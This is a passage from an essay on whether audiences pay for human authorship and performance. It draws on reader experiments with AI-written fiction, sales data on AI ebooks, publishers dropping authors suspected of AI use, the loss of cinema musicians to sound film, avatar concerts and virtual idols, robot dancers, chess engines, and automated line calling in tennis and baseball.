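Abel and Johnson tested whether a particular author's name makes readers value a story more. All 654 participants read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, then the beginning of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the rest that it came from ChatGPT. Readers who thought the story was by AI rated it lower, but they offered almost the same amount of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents. Even people who said they valued human writing more offered no less when they thought the story was by AI.

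These readers were already halfway through the story, so the result doesn't show whether they would have started a book labeled as AI-written. Most probably had no attachment to Brown beyond the biography they had just read.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) varied the author line on two 200-word stories by Claude. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. The study had only 254 readers, and these gaps could be due to chance. But the AI label's average was 4% below the human name's, not far from the 6.2% penalty that Raj and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

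The label had a much larger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They guessed 148 minutes for the "human" stories and 6 for the "AI" stories. People who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew that AI had written it. This fits the idea that readers admire an achievement, although they may assume that a story they like took longer to write.

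### Three times as many books

Sales records show which books readers spend their own money on. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. By then, a detector found AI text in over 60% of a sample. The share was highest for travel books and among the lowest for romance and general fiction.

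Good books became a smaller share of new releases, but their total number rose. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new books used to be worth reading, and that 150 of 3,000 are now. A reader who picks at random is half as likely to find a good one, but a reader who follows reviews has 50 more to choose from. Reimers and Waldfogel, who judged quality by the number of ratings a book attracted, found this pattern except among the 200 most popular new books in each category and month, which were no more popular than before. They estimate that AI books made readers about 7% better off in 2025.

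Books with AI text attracted 61% fewer ratings than comparable human-written ones, and the gap was shrinking. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books by the same author, just over a third of it remained.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses daily sales data for 14,419 self-published genre novels released since January 2023. Novels with more than a quarter of their text generated by AI made up 20% of the titles but earned 11.3% of the revenue in the weeks around their release. Their share of all copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The most successful of these novels sold 80,431 copies for $643,000.

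The same data suggest that human authors are earning less per book. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold, but this comparison exaggerates the change because the sample starts almost empty in January 2023. A fairer comparison counts only sales in the first 90 days after release. By that measure, revenue per book for novels with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern would be expected if AI books were taking readers from human ones, though fantasy may simply have been in fashion.

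The detector may have missed some AI-written books. In the blind test, an earlier version of it caught 97% of the passages from prompted AI but only 3% of those from fine-tuned AI.

### What authors earn

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before 2023, because those authors now release more books. But an author who publishes three novels a year for the money that two used to bring in is worse off, even though she is still in the market. The number of ratings for human-written books also held steady in their data, which conflicts with the fall in revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found. The two studies cover different books, and the number of ratings doesn't reflect price cuts.

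In a survey of 258 published British novelists, 39% said AI had already reduced their income and 85% expected it to do so in future, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Worried novelists may have been more willing to answer, and the survey asked for opinions rather than financial accounts. Many attributed the drop in income to losing other work as well as to competition from AI books, the radio station Mansfield 103 reports. Novelists who depend on other work, such as writing advertisements, can therefore lose their living even if their readers remain loyal.

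Amazon has done little to slow the supply of AI-generated books. It requires authors to disclose AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers, and it limits each author to three new self-published Kindle titles a day, according to AI Business' *The AI-generated Books Trend is Getting Worse*.

The South African romance writer who uses the name Coral Hart has published more than 370 books in 20 months, while that limit would have allowed about 1,800. She told AFP that she writes the concept, characters and outline, has AI draft the text, and pays a proofreader to remove "AI tells" (The Straits Times, *370 books in 20 months*, 2026). She says she has sold over a million copies and earned more than $1 million. The total is hard to assess because earlier press reports gave her about 50,000 sales from her first 200 or so novels. She is also about to sell AI software to other authors.

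### Books withdrawn on suspicion

Traditional publishers have reacted much more strongly. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and withdrew the British one. Ballard had first published the book herself, and early readers liked it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Others then objected to the prose and suspected AI. Ballard said a friend who edited the book had used AI without telling her. The publishing researcher Rachel Noorda argues in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) that Hachette responded more to the market than to principle, since it acted only after readers and reviewers complained.

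Later cases depended on whether authors could prove how they had written their work. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million in July 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agents said they could no longer substantiate his account of writing the novel, but they didn't say that AI had written it. Falade says that the work is his and that he has time-stamped drafts. In October the Quebec publisher Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of some of his files. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that Boréal couldn't establish how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definite answer. Orélien denies using it.

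The Commonwealth Short Story Prize kept its winners after critics accused a writer named Nazir of using AI for "The Serpent in the Grove". The magazine Granta asked Claude about the story, and Claude's response was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", as quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Nazir insisted that he wrote it. The prize's organisers refused to use AI detectors, examined drafts and notes, and interviewed the regional winners. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, announced that they were satisfied that none of the winners had used AI.

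Detection of AI-written text has improved quickly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Detection is less useful for manuscripts that a person and a model have both worked on, and publishers who cancelled contracts because a text was probably AI-written would sometimes ruin an honest author.

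Publishers' fears are only indirect evidence of what readers want. American law gives no copyright to text that a machine wrote without enough human contribution, so a publisher has reason to avoid such a book even if readers would enjoy it.

### Which books need an author

Readers care least about human authorship in unsigned text, such as product descriptions and horoscopes, because they have no author in mind.

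Readers of genre series look for an author's name mainly as a guide to what kind of book they will get. They want another book like the last one, and soon. In Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), Hart says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least once a month, and that she knows of some who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. Readers of those authors were already buying a brand without knowing who wrote the text. Subscriptions make it easier still to switch to AI books, since members of Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pay nothing extra to try an author they don't know. In genres with more titles on the service, human novels had a smaller lead in sales.

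Successful genre novels also resemble AI writing more than they resemble literary fiction, at least in wording. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that also occur in a handful of other books. Such phrases made up 42% of bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37% of self-published bestsellers without any, and 19% of novels that had won or contended for major literary awards.

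Fans buy a celebrity memoir for the life it describes, and they would probably accept any competent prose so long as the memories were real. AI therefore threatens ghostwriters about as much as it threatens film extras, while the celebrities they write for are as safe as film stars.

Literary novelists and memoirists who write their own books sell their reputation along with the text. Their readers follow their careers, go to festivals and care whether the author lived through something like the events in the book. An accusation can therefore destroy a book's value even if the text stays the same. Fourteen bidders competed for Falade's manuscript, and the deal later collapsed although the manuscript had not changed.

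### Feeling fooled

The readers who praised *Shy Girl* before the accusations liked the writing, and it didn't get worse afterwards. On this view, their enjoyment showed their real taste, and any later disgust was snobbery. Koestler thought the same of people who reject a perfect forgery.

A reader may enjoy a story and still feel cheated when she learns that AI wrote it. Her anger shows that she wanted a human author as well as a good text, and her belief that a person had imagined the story was part of what she paid for. Novelists' incomes depend on whether her preference for human authors is strong enough to change what she buys next.

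There is little good evidence on whether readers care who wrote a story. One-star ratings are a weak measure because people can leave them without buying the book. Sales of Orélien's novel slowed after he was accused of writing it with AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026), but he was also accused of plagiarism, and sales of most novels slow over time.

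Sellers apparently expect readers to mind AI writing. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel as Coral Hart urges authors to keep AI use quiet* (2026) reports that Hart advises authors who use AI not to disclose it, and none of the 14,419 novels in the sales study told buyers whether it contained AI text. Hart has received death threats, though, which would be reason enough to keep quiet even if authors thought most readers were indifferent.

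Amazon could answer much of this question by showing authors' AI declarations to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves buy. Until readers can see those declarations, those who prefer human writers can act on that preference mainly by choosing authors they already know something about. That helps established novelists and makes it harder for beginners to find their first readers.

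## Does a live show need people on stage?

Musicians, dancers and comedians, unlike novelists, do much of their work in front of an audience. Machines have been able to take over some of that work since the 1890s, so there is more than a century of evidence on when audiences will accept a show with nobody on stage.

### Player pianos and talking films

Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. A perforated paper roll directed streams of air that pushed down the keys. A person only had to pump the pedals, as Ozimek notes in his essay for EIG. The machine could replace a bar pianist completely, yet bars went on hiring pianists, and the player piano is now a curiosity.

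Cinema musicians fared much worse. Film had created their jobs. The first exhibitors showed films without music, but the show lacked the glamour people expected of a theatre, so cinemas began to hire musicians in large numbers, according to the union journal *International Musician* (1931). About 20,000 worked in American cinemas by 1928. After the success of *The Jazz Singer* in 1927, studios began supplying recorded music with the film. Within two years 9,885 of those musicians had lost their jobs, according to a government estimate reprinted in *The Birth of the Talkies*. In New York the number working in cinemas fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

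The Depression began in the same years and could have put many cinema musicians out of work by itself. To separate its effect from that of sound film, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., which it believed the slump had affected less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound. Cinemas for white audiences had cut 108 musicians, or 60% of those they employed, and cinemas for Black audiences had cut 21, or 91%, leaving two. People were also still going to the cinema. In July 1929 the general manager of the Fox studio said that cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928.

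The American Federation of Musicians, the main union, set up a Music Defense League to persuade the public to demand live players. The league spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. One advertisement, which ran in some 600 newspapers, showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, according to Time's *Weber v. Robots*. The union's president told members that their troubles were temporary and cinemas would soon return to "the human element", according to *The Birth of the Talkies*. In San Francisco the union sued, without success, to make cinemas keep an organist or orchestra. In New York nearly 5,000 people attended a meeting that launched a campaign to bring live music back to cinemas. But audiences had embraced sound films, according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, and recorded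 music also had the advantage of being the same at every showing.

Sound film also created work, though not for the musicians who had lost theirs. Studios competed for songwriters, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 to write the music and lyrics for one film. The stagehands' and projectionists' union grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, partly because many cinemas now needed two licensed projectionists for each machine. Cinemas had no arrangement for moving musicians into those jobs.

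These events suggest that live music disappeared where it accompanied something else and survived where people had come for the players. The cinema orchestra sat in a dark pit while everybody looked at the screen. A hotel pianist also plays while people do something else, but the guests can see him, and he adds to the impression of luxury the hotel is selling.

Stage actors are an exception. In June 1929, 20 of 22 managers at a convention of local theatre companies complained that talking pictures were destroying their business. Audiences had come to watch their actors in person, but films brought Broadway stars to small towns. Physical presence protected the actors from imitation, but it did not stop audiences from finding something they liked better. Trammell predicts that machines will also offer something audiences prefer.

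### Counting musicians

One reader objected that the number of American musicians in Ozimek's count had not kept up with the population. As a rough check, the table divides the Census Bureau's historical figures for "musicians and music teachers" by the population, using the 1900 and 1910 totals in Wikipedia's *1910 United States census* and the census totals for later years.

| Year | Musicians | Population | Musicians per 100,000 people |
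|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,000 | 76 million | 121 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 92 million | 151 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 123 million | 134 |
| 1940 | 167,000 | 132 million | 127 |
| Today (Ozimek's count) | 200,000 | about 340 million | 59 |

To match the 1910 rate, the United States would need about 510,000 musicians. But the older figures include people who only taught music, while Ozimek's count covers musicians and composers. If teachers made up half of the 1900 figure, or three fifths of the 1910 one, the number of performers per head has not fallen. That is possible, because many people earned a living by giving piano lessons at home. Figures from before 1910 are also at best roughly comparable with later ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930*.

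The census is a poor measure of lost work for musicians because it counts people by occupation even when they are unemployed. Its total rose slightly between 1930 and 1940, although cinemas had cut half their musicians. Paid hours would be a better measure. People today also hear far more music than they did in 1900, when somebody usually had to play it for them. Even if there are as many performers per person as before, they play a much smaller share of the music people hear live.

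### Why concerts grow dearer

Live musicians also face the rising relative cost that Baumol and Bowen described, because a concert takes as much labour as it ever did. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes their example of a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which needs four people for 45 minutes each, or three hours of work in total.

Suppose a factory worker earns $20 an hour and makes ten shirts an hour, so the labour in a shirt costs $2. If the musicians earn the same hourly wage, the Schubert quartet costs $60, or as much as 30 shirts. Now new machines let the factory worker make 20 shirts an hour, and his pay doubles to $40. The labour in a shirt still costs $2. The musicians' pay has to double too, or they will leave for the factory, so the same performance now costs $120, or 60 shirts, twice as many as before.

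The listener can still afford a ticket, because her pay has doubled along with the price. But everything that machines produce, including recorded music, is now cheaper by comparison. Musicians keep their jobs and earn more if audiences spend their higher incomes on concerts, but if audiences switch to cheaper entertainment, concerts stay expensive and fewer people play in them.

Performing companies have coped by hiring smaller casts, using simpler sets, playing in larger halls and raising money from donors and governments. Research up to the mid-1990s found that these adjustments, along with rising demand, had prevented the steadily growing deficits that Baumol and Bowen's theory implied. Hiring a smaller cast may save a company, but it leaves fewer jobs for performers.

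The theory also assumes that other employers compete for the same workers. If AI took over much of the other work, the factory would no longer be trying to hire the violinist, and people who lost other jobs might try to earn money by performing. Concerts could then become cheaper and more numerous while the average musician earned less.

### What the musician's presence adds

In *Live music enhances self-reported audience immersion and physiological synchrony compared to live-streaming* (2026), Carter, Laurinavičiūtė and colleagues tested whether live music affects people differently by giving two groups the same concert. They did this at a concert hall in Bristol, with a classical trio one night and a jazz trio the next. People who agreed to wear a heart monitor drew a coloured ball from a bag, and its colour determined whether they watched in the hall or on a live 85-inch screen in a nearby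 studio.

The people in the hall reported more immersion (an average of 5.9, against 5.3 in the studio) and a stronger emotional response (5.4 against 4.7). Their heart rates also rose and fell together slightly more, but any synchrony was faint in both rooms. The average correlation between two listeners' heart rates was 0.016 in the hall and 0.012 in the studio.

The questionnaire results are weaker evidence than the coloured balls suggest. Everyone who declined a monitor went to the hall, where they made up about three quarters of the 243 people who answered questions. They had paid full price, while the people with monitors had discounted tickets, so those without monitors may have been keener on the music to begin with.

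A Dutch experiment avoided that problem by assigning all 130 participants at random. For *Musician presence and its effects on physiological and psychological well-being* (2026), Becker, Peters and colleagues had first-year arts students watch six classical and pop performances in Rotterdam, either in the room with the musicians or on a cinema screen in the same building. Students in the room rated the music 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale and felt more moved by it. Their heart rates were also about four beats a minute higher. The researchers had expected live music to increase the variation in time between heartbeats, which doctors treat as a sign of good health, but found no such effect.

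Heart rate is an unreliable guide to enjoyment. Students who liked the music more did not have faster hearts, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the live group simply moved more. An earlier experiment, *How Live Performance Moves the Human Heart*, found slower heart rates at a live performance than when people heard a recording ten weeks later.

Asthagiri and Loui instead measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. In *From lab to concert hall* (2026), 21 listeners each sat alone in a Boston concert hall with their eyes closed and heard four movements of Bach for solo violin. The violinist Joshua Brown played two on stage, and loudspeakers played the other two at matched volume from recordings he had made in the same hall. Live playing gave the listeners more pleasure. In the fast movements, their brain activity also followed the rhythm of the notes about 31% more closely when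 Brown played live.

This suggests that presence affects people even when they can't see the player. However, all 21 participants had musical training, 12 were at least somewhat acquainted with Brown, and a violin does not sound quite like a loudspeaker. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from knowing that he was there.

In all these experiments, a person made the music in both conditions. The results therefore suggest that live performers have an advantage over streams and recordings of themselves, but they do not show how an audience would respond to a robot violinist or a projected singer. Participants also did not have to pay more for the live version, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the low cost and comfort of watching at home may outweigh the benefit of a musician's presence.

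### Who still buys tickets

Ticket sales show that many people pay to see live performances. Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, counted 151 million people at its events in 2024, up from 98 million in 2019. Part of that growth came from buying other promoters and expanding abroad. The total also doesn't show how many musicians shared the ticket money, and a few stars take most of it.

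Theatre has been weaker. Broadway shows sold 14.7 million tickets in the season that ended in May 2025, about as many as in 2018–19. Revenue was a record $1.89 billion, but prices in general had risen by about a quarter since 2018–19, so revenue had fallen by roughly a sixth in real terms. Small music venues have also struggled to regain their pre-pandemic audiences. Cheap recordings have not ended live performance, but not all venues have shared in the large promoters' growth.

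### Concerts without the star

Some of those tickets are for shows in which the star never appears. Most such shows still employ human performers, as the table shows.

| Show | What the audience sees | Performers out of sight | Performers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA Voyage, London | The four singers as they looked in the 1970s | The singers and younger doubles, recorded in advance | Ten musicians |
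| Whitney Houston hologram tour | A projection of the late singer | A double, recorded in advance | Band and dancers |
| Hatsune Miku concerts | A turquoise-haired cartoon singer | A voice actress, recorded in advance | Band |
| PLAVE concerts | A Korean boy band of animated characters | Five singers, performing live | Occasional guests |

ABBA Voyage opened in May 2022 in a 3,000-capacity arena built for the show. The band's four members, all about 70 or older, had spent five weeks performing their songs in suits covered with markers while 160 cameras recorded their movements. About 1,000 visual-effects artists used the recordings to create younger versions of them, which appear on a giant screen. The show cost about £140 million, and more than a million people saw it in its first year.

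The ABBA show has run for years, so demand did not end with the first curious visitors. But ticket totals don't distinguish fans who return from tourists who go once. ABBA had not toured since 1980 and had refused to reunite, so the show replaced no ABBA concerts. It employed many animators and gave ten musicians steady work in one city, which touring players rarely have. Other performers may still have lost business, because visitors could have spent the evening and the money on a different show.

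The effect on jobs would be different if stars who could still tour sent avatars instead. A touring singer takes a band, dancers and a support act with her, and a producer who wanted to save money could record all of them once. ABBA's producers kept a live band, and Carter and colleagues report results that suggest a commercial reason for doing so. They place avatar concerts between live and recorded performance, and think these concerts may need to reproduce the feeling of sharing a space to match a live one.

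Concerts by projections of dead stars have drawn much smaller audiences than ABBA Voyage. A projection of the rapper Tupac Shakur caused a sensation at the Coachella festival in 2012, where Snoop Dogg and Dr. Dre performed in person, but no tour followed. A projection of Roy Orbison toured with a live orchestra in 2018, and the Whitney Houston show began in Britain in 2020. In 2025, *Elvis Evolution* in London drew complaints from visitors who had expected a lifelike digital Elvis in concert but got mostly old footage, with actors. Their disappointment was partly about quality, so better projections might win some of them back.

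These shows competed with tribute acts, which employ a living singer to perform the same songs, but took no work from the stars, who were dead. A projection that appears with a live band and dancers replaces only the tribute singer.

### Characters with people inside

Virtual idols are pop stars who exist only as animated characters. Hatsune Miku, the best known, began in 2007 as a Japanese software package that lets anyone make a synthetic voice sing. Its makers built the voice from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita, and fans wrote most of the songs. Miku has filled arenas for more than a decade, and fans return to an annual event in Japan. Many fans on the 2024 North American tour knew she wasn't real but still wanted her to seem present, and they complained when the organisers showed her on an ordinary video screen instead of the transparent one that makes her appear to stand on stage.

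PLAVE is closer to a conventional band. Five men sing, dance and joke with the audience in real time from backstage, and software transfers their movements to animated characters. In November 2025 the group played two nights at Gocheok Sky Dome, the largest indoor venue in Seoul. Fans therefore don't need to see a performer's face, but in PLAVE's case people still do all the performing.

Fans also care about the person who plays a virtual character. Kizuna AI, the Japanese character who made this kind of online performance popular from 2016, had one voice actress until 2019, when her producers began using several. Many viewers objected, although the drawing had not changed. In 2022, when the managers of the Chinese virtual group A-SOUL retired a character, fans protested because they believed the woman who played her had been overworked and underpaid.

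A hidden performer can have a bond with her audience much like a film star's. But the company owns the character, and she usually can't take its name or face with her when she leaves, which weakens her position in pay negotiations. Virtual idols have probably added more work for singers and actors than they have removed, though on worse terms than an equally popular singer would get performing under her own name.

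### An AI streamer and AI salespeople

Neuro-sama doesn't even have a hidden performer. A British programmer known as Vedal put the character on the live-streaming site Twitch in December 2022. A language model writes its remarks, and a synthetic voice speaks them while an animated girl moves her lips. The character chats with viewers, sings and plays video games.

At the start of 2026, Vedal's channel had more paying subscribers than any other on Twitch. That was during an annual marathon in which new subscriptions extend the broadcast, so the figure overstates the channel's usual support. But viewers had by then been paying to watch an AI for three years, which is hard to attribute to novelty.

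People are still a large part of what viewers watch. Vedal appears as a cartoon turtle and argues with his creation, human streamers come on as guests, and human artists draw the characters. Much of the comedy comes from Vedal's failure to control what he made. The show has created work for him and some of his collaborators, but it also takes up many hours that viewers could have spent watching human streamers. Nobody could point to a streamer who lost a job to the show, but a few may have smaller audiences because of it.

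Avatars that sell goods on live video replace people more directly. Chinese merchants hire hosts to demonstrate products for hours at a time, and by 2023 software companies were selling digital copies of a host for as little as 8,000 yuan, about $1,100. In June 2025, digital copies of the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold 55 million yuan of goods in about six hours on a shopping site run by the technology company Baidu. Luo was already famous, and the publicity around the experiment must have helped sales.

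An unknown host is in a weaker position. Suppose a shop broadcasts around the clock with six hosts, each working four hours. An avatar could take the five quieter shifts and leave one person to cover the evening, when most customers are watching. Viewers at four in the morning want to know whether the jacket comes in a larger size, and most have no attachment to the person who answers. The shop still needs somebody to write the script and check the answers, but one employee can do that for several broadcasts. Performing live gives these hosts little protection because the shop was paying them to keep talking, which an avatar can also do.

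### Stand-up comedy

A stand-up comedian needs less equipment than most live performers and depends more on the people in the room. She tries a joke in a small club, hears where people laugh, and changes the wording the next night. The audience knows she may fail in front of them, and they expect some truth in a story about her divorce. A language model can write jokes about divorce, but not from its own experience.

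Recorded comedy is easier to imitate than live comedy. In January 2024 an American podcast released an hour-long special in a synthetic version of the voice of George Carlin, who died in 2008. The podcast said the special was written by an AI trained on his routines. After Carlin's estate sued, a spokeswoman said that one of the human hosts had written it, and the podcast later withdrew it. The makers evidently thought that claiming an AI had written the jokes would attract more attention than the truth. The stunt worked, but it is poor evidence that people would pay to see an AI comedian every week.

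AI is more likely to reduce the comedian's income from writing for television or advertisements. Audiences could also be less impressed by her act if they began to suspect that a machine had written it. Her best defence is the part of the show nobody could have prepared, such as her answer to a heckler. But Neuro-sama can also improvise replies to its viewers, so quick answers alone won't protect a comedian whose act is mostly online.

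### Dancers and robots

Robots imitate dancers more directly than they imitate other performers. At China's televised Spring Festival gala in January 2025, humanoid robots made by Unitree twirled handkerchiefs in a folk dance. In December 2025, six Unitree robots danced and turned somersaults at a concert by the singer Wang Leehom in Chengdu. Human dancers performed alongside the robots at the gala, and the act also needed engineers to program the movements and technicians to maintain the equipment.

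After the 2025 gala, Chinese firms rented out a single humanoid for around 10,000 yuan a day, several times what an actor with speaking parts earned at Hengdian. A producer paying that much wants a robot on stage, rather than a cheap substitute for an actor. Audiences cheer a robot's somersault partly because they know how hard it is to make a machine do one. As with Dutton's sped-up pianist, some of the admiration is for the engineers, and it may fade once somersaulting robots are common. Rental prices should also fall as factories make more robots.

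The dancers most at risk are those who move in unison behind a singer, often in matching costumes. Few people in an arena could name them, and machines are good at precise repetition. They also lose work when a director generates a music video with AI. A principal dancer in a ballet company is much safer, because her audience values what a human body can do and knows that it tires and can fall.

Dance companies have used artificial figures alongside human dancers before. In *Biped* (1999), the American choreographer Merce Cunningham projected animated figures, made from the recorded movements of real dancers, onto a transparent screen in front of his company. Such a work needs some dancers to create the figures and others to perform beside them. A cheaper production could keep the projection and dismiss the company. The dancers' jobs would then depend on whether enough people noticed and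 stopped buying tickets.

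## Do people watch sport and chess to see humans compete?

Chess is the clearest test of whether people keep watching human players after machines surpass them, because machines have been better at chess for about 20 years. Dance does not yet offer the same test, since audiences have not seen a machine that is plainly better than a great ballet dancer.

IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program anybody could buy, beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. No reigning champion has played a serious match against a leading program since, because the result would not be in doubt.

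### How far ahead the machines are

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two opponents. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and the formula is:

weaker player's expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus* lists Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2840. In May 2026 CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays chess programs against each other, rated the free program Stockfish at 3792 for fast games. A player rated 200 points below his opponent should average about 0.24 a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Carlsen, 952 points below Stockfish, could expect about one draw in 120 games and no wins.

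That calculation is rough, because programs earn their ratings against other programs. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates a newer version of Stockfish at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for games that start with the pieces shuffled. Although the ratings differ, a human would not be near the top of any such list.

### Who watches whom

Chess programs have their own championship, the TCEC. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the 2026 final 59–41, its twelfth title in a row. Near-perfect players tend to draw, and in each of the two finals Stockfish won in 2019, 81 of the 100 games were draws. Organisers now start games from uneven positions and let each program play both sides, and the 2026 final had only 36 draws.

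The best audience figure for computer chess tournaments comes from the organisers. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* counted about 229,000 users during the 24 days of the first stage in 2017, or fewer than 10,000 new visitors a day, and claimed that the event rivalled the top human invitational tournaments. The human world championship match of 2021 had 613,000 people watching at once and 12.6 million hours of viewing, according to Chessdom. The 2023 match drew more than 11 million hours without Carlsen, by far the most famous player, so a large part of the audience was following the title as well as the star. The tournament that chose the 2024 challenger drew 3.9 million hours, according to Stream Hatchet's *Chess streaming proves its staying power with the Candidates Tournament 2024* (2024).

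The money also goes to human players. Gukesh D of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan began playing for the 2026 title in Geneva on 24 November. Under the match rules of FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, they share $2.5 million, and each win pays $200,000. A player who wins four games to the opponent's two collects $1.45 million, and the opponent collects $1.05 million. The players may not agree a draw before move 40. So human chess also needs rules to keep the contest lively, though FIDE can use prize money to do it. ChessBase India's *FIDE World Championship 2026 venue and sponsor reveal* (2026) reports that FIDE's call for bids put the total cost of staging the match at $8.5 million and that the software company Salesforce is sponsoring it. Chess at the 2026 Esports World Cup, a festival of competitive video games, paid another $1.5 million, of which Carlsen won $250,000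 (The Week in Chess, *Esports World Cup 2026 (Final)*, 2026).

Ordinary people are still playing chess too. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that accounts on the website Chess.com rose from 35 million in June 2020 to more than 277 million, and that users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Many accounts are idle. The investment firm CVC put daily users at 10 million when the site had 250 million members. Most of the games are between people. On 17 February 2026, users played 23 million games against one another, according to *State of Chess*, a summary of a Chess.com broadcast.

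Averre credits the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. So the figures show that unbeatable chess programs on phones didn't stop people from playing or watching, but they don't prove that the programs helped chess.

### Why players use engines and audiences watch players

The former champion Viswanathan Anand, now FIDE's deputy president, told Averre that "even casual fans of any sport want to know who the best is". Software plays chess better than any person, so Anand clearly meant the best human. Fans also want to watch that person under pressure.

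Chess programs, known as engines, make the pressure on players easier to see. In the last game of the 2024 title match, Ding Liren blundered in a drawn position and lost his title to Gukesh. Anyone following with an engine could see at once that the move lost the game, and then watch Gukesh's face as he realised it. Before engines, only strong players could have enjoyed that moment fully. The official 2026 broadcast has three human commentators, a move predictor and estimates of each player's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). FIDE's president, Timur Turlov, also wants to use AI to show viewers the threats and possibilities a grandmaster is considering.

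Professionals use engines at home to find new opening moves and check their own games. Vinay Bhat, a grandmaster who runs AI engineering at Chess.com, says in *State of Chess* that top players use engines to broaden their thinking. A player still has to remember the preparation and cope when the opponent departs from it.

Using the same tool during a game is cheating. Players in Geneva go through a security check, may not bring a phone into the playing area, and can leave the venue during a game only with an arbiter. Breaking these rules can cost them up to $10,000, and the penalties for actual cheating are much heavier. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in a tournament toilet, and FIDE later banned him for six years and took away his title. When Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, the suspicion that Niemann had cheated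 became world news, although nobody has shown that he did so in that game. Netflix released a film about the affair in April 2026.

Spectators get angry when a chess player secretly copies Stockfish, even though the moves are better, which suggests they want more than good moves. Dutton's listener reacts similarly on learning that engineers had sped up the pianist's recording. Cycling also forbids secret help from machines, even though it makes riders faster. In 2016 the sport's governing body banned the Belgian rider Femke Van den Driessche for six years over a motor hidden in a bicycle prepared for her. Such bans are partly meant to be fair to opponents, and FIDE would punish cheats even without an audience, so the punishments are weaker evidence of what audiences want than the viewing figures are.

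AI can discourage players even when audiences stay interested. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity nobody could defeat.

### Officials at the same match

In tennis and baseball, athletes and officials work in front of the same crowd. Machines have replaced some of the officials but none of the athletes.

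Tennis first used ball-tracking cameras in 2006, to settle players' challenges to line judges' calls. The Australian Open let the cameras make every line call on all courts in 2021, and Wimbledon did the same in 2025, ending 147 years of line judges there. About 300 line judges had worked at Wimbledon the year before. It kept the chair umpires and hired about 80 former line judges as match assistants, who help the umpire and step in if the system fails.

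The system failed that first summer when an operator mistakenly switched off part of the tracking on Centre Court. It missed a ball that was clearly out, and the umpire ordered the players to replay a point that Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova should have won. The club then changed the software so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking during a match, but it didn't bring back the line judges.

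Baseball leagues have been more careful to preserve the umpire's role. In South Korea's top league, cameras have judged every pitch since 2024, and the umpire hears the verdict through an earpiece and announces it. He keeps his job but no longer makes its most difficult decision. In the United States, Major League Baseball tested both full automation and a challenge system in its minor leagues. It adopted the challenge system for the 2026 season. The umpire calls each pitch, and players can challenge the call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, and the stadium screen shows where the ball went.

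| Competition | What the cameras decide | Effect on officials |
|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon, since 2025 | Every line call | About 300 line judges replaced, about 80 kept as assistants |
| French Open | No official calls | Line judges stay |
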